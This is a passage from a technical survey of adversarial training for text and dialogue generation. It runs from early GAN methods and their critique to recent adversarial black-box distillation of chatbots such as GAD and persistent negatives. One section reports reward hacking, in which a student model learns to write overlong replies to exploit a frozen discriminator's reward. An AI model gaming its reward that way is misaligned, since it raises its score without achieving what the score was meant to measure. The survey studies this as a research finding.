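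Professor forcing tripled the training time and brought little benefit for text. A character-level model's loss fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, and a word-level model did not improve. The method helped more when the output was much longer than the training sequences. Lamb and colleagues trained a handwriting model on 50-step samples, enough for a few letters, and had it write for 1,000 steps. Volunteers preferred the professor-forced version in 77% of 768 comparisons. In speech synthesis, the method did not help when training sequences were shorter than 100 steps. Most chat replies are shorter than that, so it probably would not improve them much.

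### One score for the reply, or one for each word

A single probability is a poor reward when the discriminator is too accurate. In Xu and colleagues' tests on restaurant reviews, a standard classifier correctly identified the source of a review 98% of the time. It gave rewards close to zero to both "Love it!" and the more informative "Both had the brisket and it was delicious".

Tuan and Lee's StepGAN, which scores every word and averages the scores, rests on a simple identity. Let $Q_t$ be the score that a reply can expect, on average, given its first $t$ words. Averaged over everything the generator might write, $Q_t$ is the same at every position and equals the average score of a finished reply. For replies of $M$ words,

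$$\mathbb{E}[D(x,y)] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}[Q_t].$$

This justifies using the mean of the word scores as the verdict on the reply, but it does not determine the individual scores. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have the same mean as three scores of 0.5. In practice, the individual scores seem sensible. For the question "what's your name?", the scores changed most during training at "john" and "sorry", the words that distinguish "I'm john" from "I'm sorry".

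Tuan and Lee tested StepGAN on a counting puzzle with known answers. Given a list of digits, the model picks one and gives the number of digits before it, the digit itself, and the number of digits after it. For the list 1, 8, 3, the correct answers are 0-1-2, 1-8-1 and 2-3-0. Likelihood training got 87.1% of its top answers right, Monte Carlo rewards 88.6%, and StepGAN 90.9%. A version that gave earlier words more weight reached 93.0%. In film dialogue, that version cut the number of generic replies from about 116,000 to 51,000, but the share of replies that judges found coherent fell from 51% to 45%. An update took about a fifth of the time of a Monte Carlo update.

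Olabiyi, Khazane and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-turn Dialogue Response Generation in an Adversarial Learning Framework*, took the geometric mean of the discriminator's word scores. If three words score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.60 but the geometric mean is 0.20, so one badly wrong word can give the whole reply a low score. Their discriminator reads the reply in both directions and starts from the generator's encoding of the dialogue history. They had first tried a discriminator that scored the reply as a whole. Its scores were nearly all very high or very low, and the generator produced mostly generic replies.

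Their system, hredGAN, also uses the discriminator after training to rank candidate replies. It generates 64 replies from different random noise and returns the one the discriminator scores highest. On film dialogues, human judges gave it an average ranking score of 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for VHRED, a non-adversarial model that can also vary its replies but has no way to choose among them. When hredGAN generated only one candidate, Olabiyi and colleagues saw no appreciable improvement in its replies, so most of the benefit seems to come from the ranking.

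The generator also had an *attention* mechanism, which let it refer back to individual words of the last message. Adding attention to the basic likelihood-trained model reduced its perplexity on the film data from 36.0 to 19.0. The full adversarial system had a perplexity of 24.1, so its improvement on the basic model's 36.0 cannot be credited to the discriminator.

### Rewarding what a language model finds hard to predict

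DP-GAN replaces the classifier with a second language model. The reward for each word is that model's loss,

$$R(y_k) = -\log D(y_k \mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}).$$

Training lowers this loss on generated text and raises it on human text. The second model therefore learns to predict the words the generator tends to choose, and the generator gets a higher reward for choosing others. The reward is 0.69 for a word with a predicted probability of 0.5, 4.61 for a probability of 0.01, and 6.91 for 0.001. By contrast, Xu and colleagues describe a classifier that gives 0.997 to a fairly novel sentence and 0.998 to a very novel one. The method also takes little compute, because one pass through a text scores all its words, while the compute needed for Monte Carlo completions grows with the square of the length.

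The danger is that nonsense is also hard to predict, so the generator may be rewarded for it. The second model's probabilities must add up to 1, so when training lowers the probability of human wording, it may raise the probability of nonsense and thus reduce the reward for it. This isn't guaranteed, which is one reason to keep training the generator on human text too.

In the dialogue test, the number of distinct word pairs rose from 4,400 with likelihood training to 10,800 with DP-GAN, although DP-GAN produced 20% more words. A version of SeqGAN with an ordinary classifier produced 4,500. Annotators gave DP-GAN the best average rank overall, 1.55 compared with 1.64 for SeqGAN and 1.87 for likelihood training, but they found SeqGAN more fluent.

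### Getting a gradient through a choice of words

When the reward is the score of the finished reply, a policy gradient estimate is correct on average (it has no *bias*) but changes a lot from one sample to the next (it has high *variance*), because the score rates the sampled reply without indicating which change would improve it. Olabiyi and colleagues tried policy gradient with word-level rewards and found training unstable.

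The alternative is to give the discriminator a blend of words, which changes smoothly as the generator's probabilities change. *Gumbel-softmax* makes a blend that stays close to a random choice. For each word $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, it draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes the noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$. Picking the word with the largest $\log \pi_i + g_i$ is exactly the same as sampling from the generator's probabilities. Since picking the largest has no useful gradient, a softmax takes its place:

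$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how close the blend is to a single word. Suppose the generator has written "I'm" and is choosing between three words:

| Word | Probability $\pi$ | Noise $g$ | $\log \pi + g$ | Share at $\tau = 1$ | Share at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.31 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
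| tired | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| busy | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.80 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Ordinary sampling with this noise would pick "tired". At a temperature of 1, the discriminator reads a mixture of words that no person could have typed, so the gradient is biased. At 0.1, it reads nearly pure "tired", but the gradient is more erratic. A word's share $y$ responds to a change in its own log-score (before the softmax) at a rate of $y(1-y)/\tau$. At a temperature of 1, that rate is at most 0.25. At 0.1, it can reach 2.5 when two words are nearly tied, and it is almost zero when one word has nearly all the share.

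*Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* uses a closely related method in a system called AIM. AIM draws random noise once, at the start of the reply, and then takes a low-temperature softmax at every word without adding Gumbel noise. The variance of its gradient grows nearly with the square of $1/\tau$, so cutting the temperature $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1 could raise the variance almost a hundredfold.

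### Averaging word vectors

The blend can also come straight from the generator's probabilities. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Response Generation via GAN with an Approximate Embedding Layer*, gave the discriminator the average of all word vectors, weighted by probability:

$$\hat{e} = \sum_j \pi_j e_j,$$

where $e_j$ is the vector for word $j$. A little noise in the generator's hidden state adds variety. The result approximates a real word only if one word has nearly all the probability. If "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5, the average lies halfway between their vectors, where there may be no word at all. Human replies always consist of exact word vectors, so the discriminator could learn to spot averages instead of bad replies.

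Xu and colleagues trained GAN-AEL's generator to bring the discriminator's internal features for the generated reply closer to those for the human reply, which gave a steadier gradient than the classification loss. They also froze the generator's encoder and output layer during adversarial training, and found that this made the replies much more grammatical.

The discriminator's size also mattered. The average relevance score was 0.683 when the discriminator read only single words, 0.736 when it also read pairs, and 0.713 when it read triples too. Xu and colleagues think this is because a weak discriminator misleads the generator, while a very strong one finishes learning before the generator has had time to improve.

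Three annotators compared GAN-AEL with Li and colleagues' policy gradient system on Chinese forum conversations. They saw ten replies from each system to each of 200 messages, and judged the replies by diversity when they were equally relevant. They preferred GAN-AEL 61% of the time and the policy gradient system 13%. This is the most direct evidence here for blending over policy gradient, but the two systems also had different discriminators and training losses. AIM's developers also wrote in 2018 that GAN-AEL's original training data contained a large part of its test data. If so, the comparison may have favoured whichever system memorised more.

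### Adding a reward for relevance

A discriminator that reads the history can penalise irrelevant replies, but AIM also rewards relevance directly. Its discriminator turns the message and the reply into separate vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. It learns to widen the gap between the human reply's score and the generated one's, while the generator learns to close it. To this AIM adds a term for *mutual information*, the amount that a reply reveals about the message it answers. As in the reranking system that Li and colleagues used for comparison, a second network predicts the message $S$ from the reply $T$, but AIM uses the prediction during training. The generator maximises

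$$\mathbb{E}[\log q(S \mid T)],$$

where $q$ is the second network's probability. Apart from a constant, this is a lower bound on the mutual information. If "do you like jazz?" has a probability of 0.001 given the reply "I don't know" and 0.05 given "I prefer the blues", the replies earn −6.9 and −3.0 respectively.

AIM handles discrete words in both ways. It passes the discriminator's gradient through blended words, but uses policy gradient for the mutual-information term because sending a gradient back through both networks took too much memory.

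The extra term mainly improved relevance. On Reddit conversations, BLEU rose from 1.83 with the discriminator alone to 2.04, and on Twitter from 0.62 to 0.85. The share of distinct word pairs barely changed on Reddit, from 0.199 to 0.205, and fell on Twitter from 0.102 to 0.092. DAIM, a further version, also trains the second network adversarially, to write plausible messages for a given reply. It raised the share to 0.220 on Reddit and 0.137 on Twitter, but required 3.5 times as much computation as likelihood training. Human replies on Reddit had a share of 0.616, and judges found them more informative than DAIM's 61.5% of the time. DAIM beat likelihood training by a smaller margin, 53.2% to 46.8%.

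## Why did adversarial text generation fall behind, and why has it returned?

Most developers of adversarial text generators between 2016 and 2018 reported better text than likelihood training produced. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Language GANs Falling Short*. (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a generator trained against a discriminator.) They argued that many comparisons had ignored variety, and showed that a plain likelihood-trained model did better than the adversarial ones once they adjusted one setting at generation time. Adversarial training returned in 2025 for a different purpose, to teach a small language model to imitate a larger one using only the larger model's text.

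### Mode collapse

If people answer "how are you?" in ten ways, each 10% of the time, and a generator always answers "I'm fine", the generator shows an extreme case of mode collapse. A judge who reads its replies one at a time will find nothing wrong, because a person could have written each of them.

An optimal discriminator would detect the excess, giving "I'm fine" a score of $0.1/(0.1+1)$, or about 0.09, and each of the nine missing replies a score of 1. But policy gradient training uses only replies that the generator samples, and this generator always samples "I'm fine". Its baseline therefore settles at 0.09 too. Subtracting the baseline from the reward leaves zero, so no update moves the generator towards the nine replies that would score higher.

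Training also pushes the generator into this state, because until the next discriminator update, the generator's reward is highest when it concentrates on the best-scoring reply. Caccia and colleagues saw the entropy of their generator's output drop sharply as soon as they switched from likelihood training to adversarial training.

The usual quality scores could not show this. In Yu and colleagues' synthetic test, where a lower score is better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best of three later adversarial systems scored 6.91. Caccia and colleagues took a likelihood-trained model that scored 9.40 and made it favour its most probable words, which improved its score to 5.50. When they made it choose those words almost exclusively, it scored 4.58, better than every adversarial system, by repeating a single sequence. BLEU has the same weakness, since a model that repeats one good sentence gets a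 perfect score.

### Comparing models at every temperature

Caccia and colleagues changed the *sampling temperature* $\alpha$, which raises each word's probability to the power $1/\alpha$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "fine", "tired" and "busy" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Lower temperatures give safer and more repetitive text. Their news model wrote ungrammatical text at 2.0 and grammatical but often incoherent text at 1.0. At 0.7 its sentences were both good and varied, and at 0 it always produced the same sentence about a company's share price.

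A model can therefore trade diversity for quality without further training, and an adversarial generator that scores higher on quality may have just made the same trade. To check for this, Caccia and colleagues generated text from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gives each model a curve instead of a single point. One model is better than another if it has higher quality at every level of diversity.

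The table gives some of their results on news sentences. BLEU here counts shared sequences of up to five words, and higher is better. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between a model's own sentences, so lower means more variety. TextGAN and LeakGAN are adversarial systems from 2017.

| Source of the sentences | BLEU | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Human news text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
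| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

TextGAN's sentences are nearly copies of one another. The likelihood-trained model beats LeakGAN in both quality and diversity. SeqGAN is more varied than the likelihood-trained model at this temperature but much worse in quality, so these two points alone don't show which is better. The curves show that the likelihood-trained model still had higher quality when its temperature was raised to match the diversity of the adversarial systems.

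Caccia and colleagues also built their own adversarial generator, which combined improvements from several earlier systems, and tried 300 configurations of it. The likelihood-trained model had a sixth as many trials and still performed better at every level of diversity. The best adversarial configurations had the smallest learning rates and a lot of likelihood pretraining, so adversarial training changed them the least.

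Many researchers had turned to adversarial training to stop errors from building up, a problem Lamb and colleagues addressed with professor forcing. Caccia and colleagues concluded that this build-up did less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training.

BLEU is a weak measure of quality, which limits what we can conclude from the table. A model that uses only the previous four words can match human text on BLEU while producing nonsense. But Caccia and colleagues got the same ranking with a second pair of measures. They measured quality by how probable the generated sentences were under a language model trained on human text, and diversity by training a language model on the generated sentences and testing it on human text.

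All these experiments used standalone sentences, not replies, so they do not directly refute the dialogue results, but they do expose a gap in Li and colleagues' comparison. Li and colleagues' likelihood-trained model was easy to recognise as a machine with greedy decoding, which amounts to a temperature of 0, and incoherent with plain sampling, which amounts to a temperature of 1. They did not report any temperature in between, where Caccia and colleagues found the best sentences.

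### Training without likelihood

De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) suspected that likelihood pretraining limited adversarial generators by keeping them close to the solution they started from. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, they trained their generator, ScratchGAN, from random weights instead. Its first outputs were strings such as "because kicking firm transparency accommodation Tim earnings".

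A discriminator that reads whole sentences would reject all such output equally, which would give the generator nothing to learn from. ScratchGAN's discriminator instead scores the text after every word, and the reward is

$$r_t = 2D(\text{word}_t \mid \text{earlier words}) - 1,$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. The generator was trained on batches of 512 or 768 sentences, because averaging over many samples makes the policy gradient less noisy. This change improved the results most. Regularisation, which keeps the discriminator from memorising its training sentences, also helped a lot. So did word vectors pretrained on other text. With all of this in place, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained the system 50 times from different random starting points, and it never collapsed.

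ScratchGAN did slightly better than likelihood training on the *Fréchet embedding distance*, which converts sentences into vectors and compares the distributions of generated and human text. But its perplexity on news text was 154, compared with 42 for likelihood training. Perplexity favours likelihood training, which directly minimises it, but the gap is very large, and language-model scores also showed less diversity in ScratchGAN's output. One of its sentences ends "our families are coming from a friend of a family". The experiment showed that a model can learn much of a language from scratch using only a discriminator's reward, but it gave no practical reason to prefer this method over likelihood training, which was simpler and needed less computation. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) still described adversarial text generators as frequently unstable and extremely sensitive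 to their settings, with a discriminator signal that can be too weak to teach fluent language.

### What a pretrained generator changes

The newer systems use adversarial training for *distillation*, in which a small *student* model learns to imitate a larger *teacher*. The companies that own the strongest models usually sell access to their text but not to their weights or word probabilities. The standard method is to collect the teacher's replies and run likelihood training on them, but the student then learns only from the teacher's text. To learn *on-policy*, meaning from its own replies, the student needs something to score them, and using the teacher to score each one is expensive. A discriminator trained to tell the teacher's replies from the student's can score them instead.

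The student in these systems is already a capable chatbot. Its replies are fluent and mostly on topic, so the discriminator has to distinguish them from the teacher's by subtler differences than grammar. If the student writes several replies to the same prompt, some will be closer to the teacher's than others, and the discriminator can reward those. Li and colleagues' generator lost this signal when its replies became uniformly bad. The discriminator also starts from a pretrained language model, so it doesn't have to learn language from scratch during adversarial training.

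Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond SFT-to-RL* that even a pretrained model's answers can be so easy to tell from the reference answers that the discriminator's feedback becomes uninformative. They therefore train their model on the reference answers before the adversarial stage.

### GRPO and the KL penalty

The new systems update the student with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and a reward model scores them. The *advantage* of reply $i$ is its score relative to the rest of the group:

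$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Four replies with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first reply more likely and the last one less likely. GRPO is close to the policy gradient that Li and colleagues used, but its baseline is the group's average instead of another network's prediction, which saves a lot of memory. It also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a word's probability. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more replies per prompt than older methods, because each advantage is calculated relative to the other replies.

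The training objective also subtracts a *KL penalty*, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{reference model})$, where the reference model is usually a copy of the student from before this stage. The penalty is meant to keep the student from producing unusual text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. In *DeepSeekMath*'s estimate of the divergence, a word that is 100 times as probable under the student as under the reference model contributes 3.6. With the paper's value of $\beta = 0.04$, the penalty for that word is 0.14, which is mild compared with typical advantages of around 1.

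### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) combined these parts in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, calling the method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, a commercial OpenAI model, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For training, they collected the teacher's replies to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

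The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra layer that produces a single number, $D(x,y)$, after reading the prompt $x$ and the whole reply $y$. Instead of classifying replies one at a time, it compares the teacher's reply $y_T$ with the student's reply $y_S$ to the same prompt. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(x,y_T) - D(x,y_S)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry* loss, which developers also use to train reward models on human preferences. The loss is 0.69 if both replies get the same score and 0.13 if the teacher's reply scores 2 points higher. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the discriminator can't lower it by giving all replies to an easy prompt a high score.

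The student's reward is the raw score $D(x,y_S)$. This avoids the problem that motivated DP-GAN, which is that an accurate discriminator gives different replies almost the same probability. For example, raw scores of −4 and −6 correspond to probabilities of 0.018 and 0.002, which differ by only 0.016. GRPO uses the score difference of 2 and rescales it by the spread of scores in the group, so the student can learn which of its replies is better even if none would pass for the teacher's.

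Training starts with one warm-up pass through the data, in which the student learns by imitating the teacher and the discriminator learns to compare their replies. Two adversarial passes follow. For each prompt, the student writes eight replies, GRPO updates the student, and the discriminator then trains on those replies paired with the teacher's. After the warm-up, the student no longer trains directly on the teacher's text, whereas Li and colleagues had to keep adding human replies during training to stop their generator from breaking down.

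GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote its own answer to each test prompt and then rated that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's share of the two ratings' total, as a percentage, so 50 means the student did as well as GPT-4o. The table shows the results on 500 prompts from the same source as the training data, along with the average reply length in tokens. The teacher scored 51.7, and its replies averaged 329 tokens.

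| Student | Before | Imitation | GAD | Length, imitation | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat imitation for every student, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. It also did better on three sets of prompts from other sources, where imitation sometimes made the student worse. On one set, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 49.1 to 48.2 after imitation but rose to 50.4 with GAD. If GPT-4o gives its own answer 8 out of 10, a score of 50.6 means the student got about 8.2, and 52.1 means it got about 8.7.

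The 14-billion-parameter student scored higher than its teacher, which is odd for a method that rewards resemblance to the teacher. Length may partly explain this. GAD's replies were a third longer than the teacher's, and the instructions to GPT-4o list "level of detail" among the qualities to rate. The three Qwen students, whose replies grew most relative to imitation, also gained most. On these prompts the 14-billion-parameter model's replies grew from 322 tokens to 439, although Ye and colleagues say that GAD keeps the student's original reply length. Ye and colleagues also used the GPT-4o score to choose which version of each model to report, excluding versions whose replies were too long. In almost all comparisons, human annotators chose GAD's replies more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time, though people may also favour longer answers.

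The GAD student shared fewer word sequences with the teacher than the student trained by imitation did, but it scored higher. In a toy experiment, Ye and colleagues used a teacher with several separate peaks of probability and a student that could form only one. Imitation spread the student's probability over all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it where the student could match the teacher well. This may suit a small model that cannot reproduce everything its teacher does, but it is also a mild form of the behaviour that Caccia and colleagues warned about. Ye and colleagues do not report how varied the students' replies were.

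### What the student does to a frozen discriminator

*Reward hacking* means raising the training score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Ye and colleagues tested whether retraining the discriminator, as GAD does, prevents it. They trained a student by imitation, trained a discriminator on that student's replies for two passes through the data, and then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens, roughly four times the teacher's average. When they kept retraining the discriminator, training continued for thousands of steps without any sign of reward hacking.

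The frozen discriminator had been trained only on replies from a student that wrote about as much as its teacher. It had probably learned that certain kinds of detail are typical of the teacher, but it had never had to learn that 1,300 tokens of such detail are atypical. A retrained discriminator gets the overlong replies as examples of student text in the next step and can score them lower. The KL penalty was too weak to prevent these replies. Ye and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Wang and colleagues removed the penalty from their adversarial stage because it would hold the model close to the imitation-trained starting point that they wanted to correct.

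The warm-ups and the choice of loss also matter. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method. Without its own warm-up it scored 49.7, because the discriminator could easily tell its replies from the teacher's. Without the discriminator's warm-up it scored 49.0, slightly below plain imitation at 49.2. When Ye and colleagues used the older loss, which classifies each reply separately as the teacher's or the student's, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.9 instead of 48.9, losing most of its advantage over imitation (47.5).

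A larger discriminator did not help. When Ye and colleagues paired the 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. In 2017, Xu and colleagues had also found that their GAN-AEL system did best with a discriminator of medium strength.

### Persistent negatives

Retraining solves one problem and creates another, because a discriminator that always trains on the latest replies can forget earlier faults. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) address this in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They first work out what an ideal discriminator would learn from the pairwise loss. Let $\tau$ be the teacher's distribution of replies to a prompt and $q$ the distribution of the student replies used in training, the *negatives*. Consider two possible replies, $i$ and $j$, and let $d$ be the difference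 between their scores. Their contribution to the average loss is

$$\tau_i q_j \log(1+e^{-d}) + \tau_j q_i \log(1+e^{d}).$$

The first term covers cases where the teacher wrote $i$ and the student wrote $j$, and the second covers the reverse. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{d} = \tau_i q_j / (\tau_j q_i)$. This holds for every pair of replies at once if

$$D^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

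where $c(x)$ is the same for all replies to a prompt and so cancels out in GRPO. The score is thus a *log-density ratio*, built from the same ratio that determined the optimal discriminator in the original game. It shows how the choice of negatives changes the reward, even if the teacher's replies stay the same.

Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of reply, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time, and the student currently writes it 20% of the time. The ideal scores of A and B then differ by

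$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \log 16 \approx 2.77.$$

Suppose that recent versions of the student wrote A half the time and supply half of the negatives. The share of A among the negatives rises to 35%, and the gap shrinks to $\log[(0.8/0.35)/(0.2/0.65)]$, or about 2.01. The discriminator still scores A higher, but its scores change less when the student's output shifts temporarily.

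With only two kinds of reply, GRPO would cancel this change because it divides by the spread of the scores. The negatives matter when there are at least three kinds. Suppose the teacher gives a correct answer 80% of the time, a made-up one 10% and a refusal 10%. After an update, the student's made-up answers fall from 55% to 5% and its refusals rise from 5% to 55%, while its correct answers stay at 40%.

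| Reply | Teacher | Student now | Student earlier | Score, current negatives | Score, half earlier negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Made up | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.69 | −1.10 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −1.70 | −1.10 |

A discriminator trained only on the current replies scores made-up answers as highly as correct ones, because the student now produces each half as often as the teacher does. The student could then start making things up again. The discriminator penalises both faults if earlier replies are mixed into its training data.

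In Ma and colleagues' system, half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, where new comparisons replace older ones. Each comparison contains a prompt, the teacher's reply and an earlier student reply. The discriminator sees no more examples in total than in GAD, and the student still trains only on its newest replies. Gao and colleagues had earlier reused old attacks in much the same way, and *DeepSeekMath* had retrained its reward model with 10% old data. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also trained against earlier versions of their models in 2019 but found no benefit.

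Ma and colleagues compared the method with GAD on a Qwen student and a Llama student, with three training runs for each. Three language models judged the replies to four sets of prompts. Persistent negatives raised GAD's average score across the four sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. Scores were higher with persistent negatives in all 24 individual comparisons, although these are not independent, because the judges rated the same replies.

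The evidence that training became steadier is weaker. In one run of 748 updates, GAD's discriminator preferred the teacher's reply 89% of the time on average, but its accuracy fell below 50% six times. With persistent negatives, it fell below 50% only once. Six drops in 748 measurements were already few, and Ma and colleagues note that the accuracy reflects changes in both the student and the discriminator.

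### Scores that lie too close together

In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a different weakness. The pairwise loss trains the discriminator to separate the teacher's replies from the student's, but GRPO needs it to separate the student's replies from one another. These aims can conflict. If the teacher's reply scores 2 and two student replies both score 0, the discriminator's average loss is 0.13. If the student replies score −1 and 1 instead, their mean is unchanged, but the loss rises to 0.18. For a given average student score, the discriminator therefore gets the lowest loss by scoring all the student's replies the same.

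GRPO then magnifies the small differences that remain. Two replies with scores of 0.00 and 0.01 get the same advantages, −1 and 1, as two replies with scores of 0 and 5, even if the difference of 0.01 is noise. In Cui and colleagues' run of GAD, about 8.5% of the groups had a score spread less than 15% as large as the overall spread. Doubling the number of replies per prompt hardly changed that percentage.

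The remedy adds a term to the discriminator's loss that keeps each group's scores spread out like a sample from a bell curve. It then enlarges the larger score differences before GRPO uses them. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 50.2, up from 48.4 with GAD, on test prompts from the same source as the training data.

### How large are the gains?

Ma et al. and Cui et al. both retrained GAD for comparison, so their results also test Ye et al.'s claim that GAD beats plain imitation. The table shows gains in points, averaged over the four prompt sets. The GPT-4o row comes from Ye et al. and the others from Ma et al.

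| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B: GAD over imitation | Qwen2.5-7B: persistent negatives over GAD | Llama-3.1-8B: GAD over imitation | Llama-3.1-8B: persistent negatives over GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | – | 1.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

GAD scores higher in every row, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the judge. For the Qwen student, it ranges from almost nothing to nearly 2 points, even though the last three judges rated exactly the same replies. Those judges gave the GAD student average scores of 48.7, 42.6 and 45.1. Persistent negatives have a more consistent effect. Together, the two methods improve on imitation by 1.4 to 3.8 points, which is between a third of a point and one full point on the ten-point scale if the reference answer gets 8 out of 10.

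Ma and colleagues generated all replies from both models with greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0. This answers part of Caccia and colleagues' objection, because the adversarial model could not outperform the other just by sampling less randomly.

Cui and colleagues' results are less favourable to GAD. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, their smallest student, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 42.6 with GAD and 43.0 with imitation on prompts from the training source. On the same prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student gained half a point in average score with GAD, but the share of its replies that beat the reference answer fell from 17.3% to 15.9%. Both measures come from the same judge, so when differences are small, whether GAD appears to help can depend on the measure used.

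Tests with checkable answers avoid the problem of model judges, and their results are mixed. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images, adding an adversarial stage between imitation and a final stage that rewards correct answers. Average accuracy on their benchmarks was higher with the adversarial stage than without it, by 4.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Because the discriminators were used to prepare the models for further training, the result does not show what they could achieve as the only reward.

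Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* by training a 4-billion-parameter student on mathematics with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, GAD raised the student's accuracy from 24.2% to 27.5%. When the teacher scored the student's answers during training, accuracy reached 62.5%. On three other sets of competition problems, GAD raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points, and teacher scoring raised it by 18 to 36. Teacher scoring requires many more queries to the teacher, which GAD is designed to avoid. GAD may gain less because the log-density ratio rewards answers that are more typical of the teacher than of the student. A wrong solution written in the teacher's style can look typical to a discriminator that cannot check the mathematics.

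## Can a discriminator make a model speak with a given persona or attribute?

A discriminator that only separates human replies from machine-written ones cannot make a model speak as a particular person, because a fluent reply in the wrong voice still looks human. Suppose two sitcom characters speak equally often, and Ann is sarcastic in 90% of her lines and Ben in 10% of his. A generator that ignores the speaker's name and is sarcastic half the time for both matches the scripts' overall mix, so the optimal discriminator scores every line 0.5. If the discriminator also receives the name, it scores Ann's sarcastic lines $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, or 0.64, and her friendly ones 0.17. The generator can then raise its score by making Ann more sarcastic.

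Large language models are still better at sounding human than at sounding like a particular person. *Point of Order* (2025) fine-tuned models to simulate speakers at civic meetings. The models often produced lines that seemed realistic for the meeting, but they had more trouble reproducing the subtle cues that identify an individual speaker.

### The speaker's name as input or as target

phredGAN adds personas to hredGAN, the system that uses its discriminator to choose among 64 candidate replies. The generator learns a vector for each speaker and receives the vector of whoever should speak next. Olabiyi, Khazane and Mueller (2019), in *A Persona-based Multi-turn Conversation Model in an Adversarial Learning Framework*, also gave this vector to the discriminator. Olabiyi, Khazane and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Learning Framework For A Persona-Based Multi-Turn Dialogue Model*, compared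 that version, phredGAN-a, with a second one, phredGAN-d.

Let $x$ be the dialogue history, $c$ the speaker, $y$ the human reply and $\hat y$ the generated one. In phredGAN-a, the discriminator learns to maximise

$$\log D(x,c,y) + \log(1 - D(x,c,\hat y)),$$

while the generator minimises

$$-\log D(x,c,\hat y) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x,c).$$

The second term is ordinary likelihood training. *An Adversarial Approach to High-Quality, Sentiment-Controlled Neural Dialogue Generation* (2019) used the same kind of discriminator with a sentiment label in place of the speaker.

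In phredGAN-d, the discriminator does not read the speaker's name. A separate attribute classifier $q$ has to recover the name from the reply, and the generator minimises

$$-\log D(x,\hat y) - \log q(c \mid x,\hat y) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x,c).$$

The middle term is cooperative, like the sentiment classifier of Hu and colleagues.

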